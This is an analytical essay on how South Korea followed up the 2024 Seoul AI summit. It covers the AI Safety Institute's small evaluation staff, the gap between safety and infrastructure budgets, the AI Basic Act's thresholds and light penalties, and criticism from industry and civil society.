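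Korean newspapers treated the speech as industrial news. Segye Ilbo's headline, *李 ‘샌프란시스코 AI 선언’ 통해 “韓 대체불가 AI 공급망 핵심 국가로 도약”* (2026), was about Korea's place in the supply chain, and Seoul Shinmun's, *李대통령 “한국, AI 반도체 생산기지이자 공급망 파트너 될 것”* (2026), led with the country as a production base for AI chips. A ZDNet Korea report three days later, *AI 외교 첫발 뗀 정부* (2026), described the government as having taken its "first step" in AI diplomacy. The phrase may mean only that this was Lee's first step, but it is strange for a country that had hosted ten other leaders' delegations, if only by video, two years before.

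The Financial News editorial *U.S. AI Summit Showcases South Korea's Semiconductor Standing* (2026) judged the San Francisco meeting a success because it had shown how much the world needs Korean memory chips, and cited semiconductor agreements worth $950 billion. Its one sentence on rules urged Korea to "strengthen its voice in discussions on AI safety and international norms" and to take a leading role in the global order for AI. The Seoul summit was supposed to achieve this. The editorial does not mention that summit, so it does not judge it directly, but it plainly treats the work as unfinished.

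### Where binding rules stand

In May 2024, six Korean civil society groups asked governments for international rules that companies could not evade. By September 2026, such rules were further off. Seoul Shinmun's *美 “AI 국제적 통제 거부” vs EU “위험 관리 나서야”* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump rejected any global system for regulating AI at the UN General Assembly, saying that existing courts and laws could deal with problems. France and the EU proposed joint development, safety tests and independent evaluation, partly to depend less on the United States and China. The UN called for a multilateral framework to manage the risks.

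On 24 September Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House. According to ETNews's *美·中 AI 규제 온도차* (2026), Trump wanted to leave matters as they were, named the US Justice Department as the safeguard, and said China felt the same. But Xi stressed that AI must remain under human control. This partly reversed the positions of 2024, when the United States signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, which warned about models that evade human oversight, and China did not. The leaders in Seoul had also favoured stricter rules for greater risks, but the United States, the most important government among them, no longer wants new rules.

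Some Korean experts have concluded that Korea should not slow down either. On 1 October the National AI Strategy Committee held a seminar on calls to restrain AI development, which ZDNet Korea covered in *AI 속도조절 안돼* (2026). Speakers from universities and industry wanted the country to keep chasing the leaders, but to move even faster in building its ability to test and control AI. The panel in ETNews's *한국, AI '모럴 리더십' 잡아야* (2026), published on 24 October, argued that Korea could use "moral leadership" on safety and trust to win export markets. Han Duck-soo had made much the same case at the AI Global Forum in 2024. The argument is more persuasive if foreign buyers can check a Korean company's safety claims, but neither Naver nor Samsung has yet published the thresholds buyers would need to do so.

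## Did Korea do at home what it had promised?

Korea opened its AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024, six months after the summit. An official had told The Asia Business Daily in May that it would open within the year. Of the domestic measures, the institute is the most clearly tied to the summit. The science ministry called it a follow-up to the summit, according to *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024), a Yonhap report in The Korea Times. The institute's recruitment page, *AISI Career*, describes its work as "in line with the Seoul Declaration".

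### The safety institute

The institute is in Pangyo, just south of Seoul, and is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), as the science minister had announced in May. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, is a professor of information security. At the opening he said it would help Korean companies reduce risks that might hold them back abroad, "rather than working as a regulatory body". Twenty-four companies, universities and research bodies, including Naver, KT and Kakao, joined a consortium around it the same day. The institute was therefore expected both to study dangers such as loss of control and to help the firms whose products it would study. A tester that depends on the goodwill of companies has some reason to be lenient with them, though there is no evidence that this one has been.

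On the first day of Korea's AI Safety Institute, the Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* concluded that the institute had too few people for international work and thorough safety support. The article reported that the institute had eight people on loan from ETRI, would have 18 by January 2025, and would eventually have about 30. The British institute already had about 130, some reportedly on salaries as high as 200 million won.

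Kim told ZDNet Korea on 19 November 2026 that over two years the institute had tested models in the government's programme for home-grown foundation models (large models on which other companies can build services). It had also taken part in safety checks before Kakao and the National Assembly began using AI, and had studied AI agents with a research body in Singapore. Kim argued that Korea needs its own tests because a model can get different safety results in Korean and English. The work is respectable for a small body, but this account comes from its director, who gave no results.

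Kim acknowledged that companies do not give the institute access to a model just because it wants to test it, and said Korea must secure access before release through diplomacy and law. The institute also cannot approve or stop a release. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide how to act on it. Kim has also asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, so that models being tested there cannot harm other systems.

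The harshest coverage came on 28 September 2026, when two outlets reported that only six people at the institute carry out technical evaluations. Kim Dong-won (2026), in ZDNet Korea's *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, mentioned Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party, in reporting the figure. The headline of Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) compared "a mere six" (고작 6명) with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. Edaily added that the institute's budget and computing power were far behind those of Britain, the United States and Japan.

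The figure of six covers only evaluators, so the institute may still have met its target of about 30 staff. The three countries may also count evaluators differently. But even if the British figure is too high, six people cannot test many frontier models in depth, and Kim says that testing agents takes longer and needs more computing power than testing single answers.

Jung Hyun-jung (2026) took a friendlier view in ETNews's *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*. She visited the institute and a private testing company, Selectstar, and described a new competition over how far people can trust AI. The complaint was about the institute's size, and none of these reporters questioned whether Korea should have one.

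### How much money goes to safety

For 2027, the science ministry plans to spend 27.4 billion won on AI safety and trust, and 6.149 trillion won on models, computing and data. Park Jong-jin (2026) reported these figures in ETNews's *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, citing Lee Ju-hee, another Democratic Party lawmaker, who had obtained them from the ministry. The second amount is 224 times the first, up from 36 times in 2024.

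Much of the gap comes from a single project, which accounts for 3.85 trillion won for servers with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips developers use to train and run AI. Without it, the ratio would still be about 84 to 1. The safety budget is due to grow by 36% in a year, while spending on performance and infrastructure is due to grow by 116%. The safety figure covers deepfakes and ethics as well as the institute.

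The ministry had no safety budget in 2023 and got its first in 2024. The Assembly had passed the 2024 budget before the leaders met, so the figures don't show that the summit brought in money.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October 2026, Lee Ju-hee asked whether the government was pressing only the accelerator on AI. Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표* (2026) reported that the science ministry would announce safety measures in December. Both sets of figures came from the president's own party, whose members have less reason than the opposition to embarrass the government.

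### The AI Basic Act

Lawmakers first proposed a general AI law in July 2020. The bill pending during the summit lapsed a week later, when the outgoing Assembly's term ended. The new Assembly merged 19 bills into one and passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, with support from both sides, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*. That article does not mention the summit, and neither does The Korea Herald's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie Ye-eun, 2026), which reports on the law's entry into force. The summit may still have added some urgency.

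Much of the Act is about promoting AI. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) described it as setting up national bodies, supporting industry, and creating a basis for trust in AI. It also gave the safety institute a footing in law, which the institute did not have when it opened a month earlier. The duties on companies, in force since 22 January 2026, cover three areas:

- **High-performance AI.** Developers of the most advanced models must identify, assess and reduce risks, and keep a system for managing them.
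- **High-impact AI.** Companies whose systems could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights must plan for risks, explain how the systems work, protect users and keep people in charge.
- **Generative AI.** Companies must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and clearly label realistic fake images, video and sound.

The rules for high-performance AI come closest to the summit's concerns. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, the criteria include training that used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), state-of-the-art technology, and a potentially broad effect on basic rights. In January 2026 the Korean government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. The safety duties therefore applied to nobody when they took effect, though they could apply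 to a larger model later.

In Seoul, ministers had instead defined the threshold by what a dangerous model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. A count of operations measures how much work went into training, which is easy to check but only a rough guide to danger. A developer that finds a more efficient method can build a more capable model and stay below the threshold. The sixteen companies had promised to stop developing a model whose risks were too high, but neither the American guide nor The Korea Herald mentions any duty to do so.

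Jie reported that Korea was the first country to set formal safety requirements for such models. That is doubtful, because the European Union's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model is in that group once its training has used 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Korea's figure. Korea is more plausibly the first country with a comprehensive AI law in full effect.

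The penalties are light. The ministry first orders a company to correct a breach, and can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,300) if it ignores the order. Failing in these duties carries no criminal penalties, according to The Korea Herald. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if its annual revenue reaches one trillion won, among other tests. The maximum fine is 0.003% of that amount.

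For at least a year, the ministry will generally not investigate companies or impose even these fines. The American guide notes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or violations of human rights. Officials have said they may extend the grace period, depending on international standards and market conditions.

### The top-three goal under a new president

Lee Jae Myung became president in June 2025, after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. His government kept Yoon's top-three goal and the safety institute, and brought the Basic Act into force. Its new promises included more than 50,000 advanced GPUs, an "AI expressway" of computing infrastructure, and a "Basic AI Society" in which everyone can safely benefit from the technology.

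The link between rule-making and rank became less prominent. In 2024 Yoon's science secretary argued that leadership on norms would help Korea reach the top three. The February 2026 action plan of the 국가인공지능전략위원회 (National AI Strategy Committee) lists twelve areas of work, with international initiatives last. The others include infrastructure, talent, regulatory reform, defence and culture. None of the twelve has safety in its title, though the committee could address safety under another heading, such as the basic society.

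Industry responded poorly to Lee's first outline of the policy. The Asia Business Daily's *National Policy Planning Committee's 'AI Action Plan' Falls Short* reported reactions to a public presentation on 13 August 2025. One official at an IT company said the government had repeated its pledges without explaining how it would meet them. Another, at a large corporation, compared the goals to a department store catalogue. Others feared that the money would be wasted or go to big firms such as Naver and LG. The reporter seemed to agree and wrote that the presentation lacked concrete plans.

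All the critics were anonymous and worked in the industry that stood to receive the money, so their judgement is not neutral. They were judging only Lee's policy, and the article does not mention the summit. Still, it was fair to ask "how", and the government has since partly answered. The new committee held about 100 meetings in three months to draft the action plan, and the 2027 budget contains trillions of won for GPUs.

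In July 2026 the science ministry set up a team to build public AI services in-house. By November the ministry expected to fill only seven of 26 specialist posts, iNews24 reported, because several successful candidates had withdrawn and private companies pay more. The opposition wants to cancel the team's entire 2027 operating budget of 6.8 billion won, partly because other ministries and companies already run similar services.

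The most favourable assessment came from a panel that ETNews, a technology newspaper, held in May 2026 to review Lee's first year. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *중소·중견기업 AX 확대…AI 컨트롤타워 역할 재편해야*, reported the panel's view that the policy had prepared the country well. The panel was judging industrial policy, and it wanted the next four years to spread the gains beyond large companies and memory chips.

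### Too much regulation or too little protection?

Industry argues that the Basic Act is vague and came too early. The fullest version of this argument comes from ITIF, a Washington think tank, whose *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) objected to broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers", and wanted the law to cover only systems that raise new governance problems. In Korea, Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported growing support for debating amendments as soon as the law took effect, because lawmakers had written it before they fully understood how industries would use AI.

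Six days later, the same newspaper's editorial *As the 'AI Basic Act' Becomes the First in the World* (2026) called the law "a welcome step" and told the government to prevent confusion for businesses. This is milder than a charge of over-regulation, and it is better evidence of press opinion because it states the newspaper's own view.

The ministry says the law requires very little. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, told reporters in January that "the goal is not to stop AI development through regulation", and the ministry has opened a help desk for companies that are unsure of their duties. The evidence so far supports him. The law defines an AI system broadly, but the main duties apply only in the three areas, and officials believed at the time that no existing model counted as high-performance AI and no Korean service as high-impact AI. The complaint about uncertainty is more reasonable,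 since a small firm may have to pay for legal advice just to learn that it has no duties. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (July 2026), from the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, also found problems in carrying out the law.

Lawmakers amended the law twice before it took effect, the second time only two days before, according to the official contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). Three articles are numbered as insertions. All three deal with support, covering help with the cost of using AI and two kinds of research institute.

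Civil society groups made the opposite complaint in January 2026, and they aimed it at the draft action plan, not at the Act. Seventeen organisations called a press briefing to publish a 41-page opinion that they had sent to the committee. They included People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and the Institute for Digital Rights, which had both criticised the Seoul summit before it opened, as well as trade unions and women's groups. They objected that the plan:

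- concentrated on developing and using AI, with too little to control its risks or hold companies responsible;
- gave people affected by AI no rights and no means of redress;
- would let companies use personal data in its original form, against the principles of data protection;
- lacked democratic oversight.

The groups wanted the plan to protect students, patients, workers and others whom AI systems may make decisions about. In 2024 some of the same groups had asked for a say in governing AI. Now they were also asking what a person can do after a system causes harm.

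The government can point to the Basic Act in reply. Article 1 includes protecting human rights and dignity in the law's purpose. The definition of high-impact AI covers systems that could significantly affect people in areas such as hiring, loans, school assessment, police use of biometric data and decisions by public bodies, according to CSET's translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). As written, the law covers many of the people the groups had in mind.

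According to The Korea Herald, however, the government reads that definition as covering only fully automated systems, and officials said in January that no service in Korea qualified. The translated text of the law contains no such condition. If a bank's software scores loan applicants and an employee approves the result, the system seems to fit the law's wording but falls outside the government's reading. The groups' complaint is therefore also a fair criticism of the Act, although they were writing about the plan.

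Kim Myung-joo has since moved some way towards them. In his November interview he warned that people who never use AI could be harmed by tasks that others give it, and said the public must have somewhere to go for help. The institute plans to open an online portal, in early 2027 at the earliest, where people can report harm and either get information or be referred to the responsible agency. The portal would be useful, but it would not give people a right to compensation or to have a decision reversed.

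### Safety as a selling point

Korean advocates of AI safety now often argue that it will help the country sell its technology. ETNews ended a series on the subject with the October panel on "moral leadership". The guests were a science ministry official, an executive from the AI company Upstage, a law professor, an ethics professor and the head of Selectstar, the testing company that the newspaper had visited earlier in the series. No civil society group was among them. Selectstar sells the kind of testing that the panel recommended.

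Kim wants other countries to accept Korean test results so that companies need not repeat similar tests in each market. That would save exporters money, which gives even a minister who cares mainly about growth a good reason to fund evaluators. But foreign regulators have little reason to trust results from an institute that has six evaluators and no assured access to models. The export argument also does little for someone in Korea who was wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm, because exporters don't need that person's trust.

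In an editorial on 24 August 2026, ETNews welcomed the government's new AI ethics principles, which ask developers, users and the state to respect human dignity, the public good and the sustainability of humanity. The principles are voluntary, and ETNews saw value in a code that applied to the whole of society. In November Yoon Hye-sun, a law professor at Hanyang University, went much further, proposing graded licences for AI researchers and developers, and identifiers like number plates for AI systems that act on their own, ETNews reported. She argued that good rules make a country more competitive, but her licences would restrict companies far more than anything in the Basic Act.
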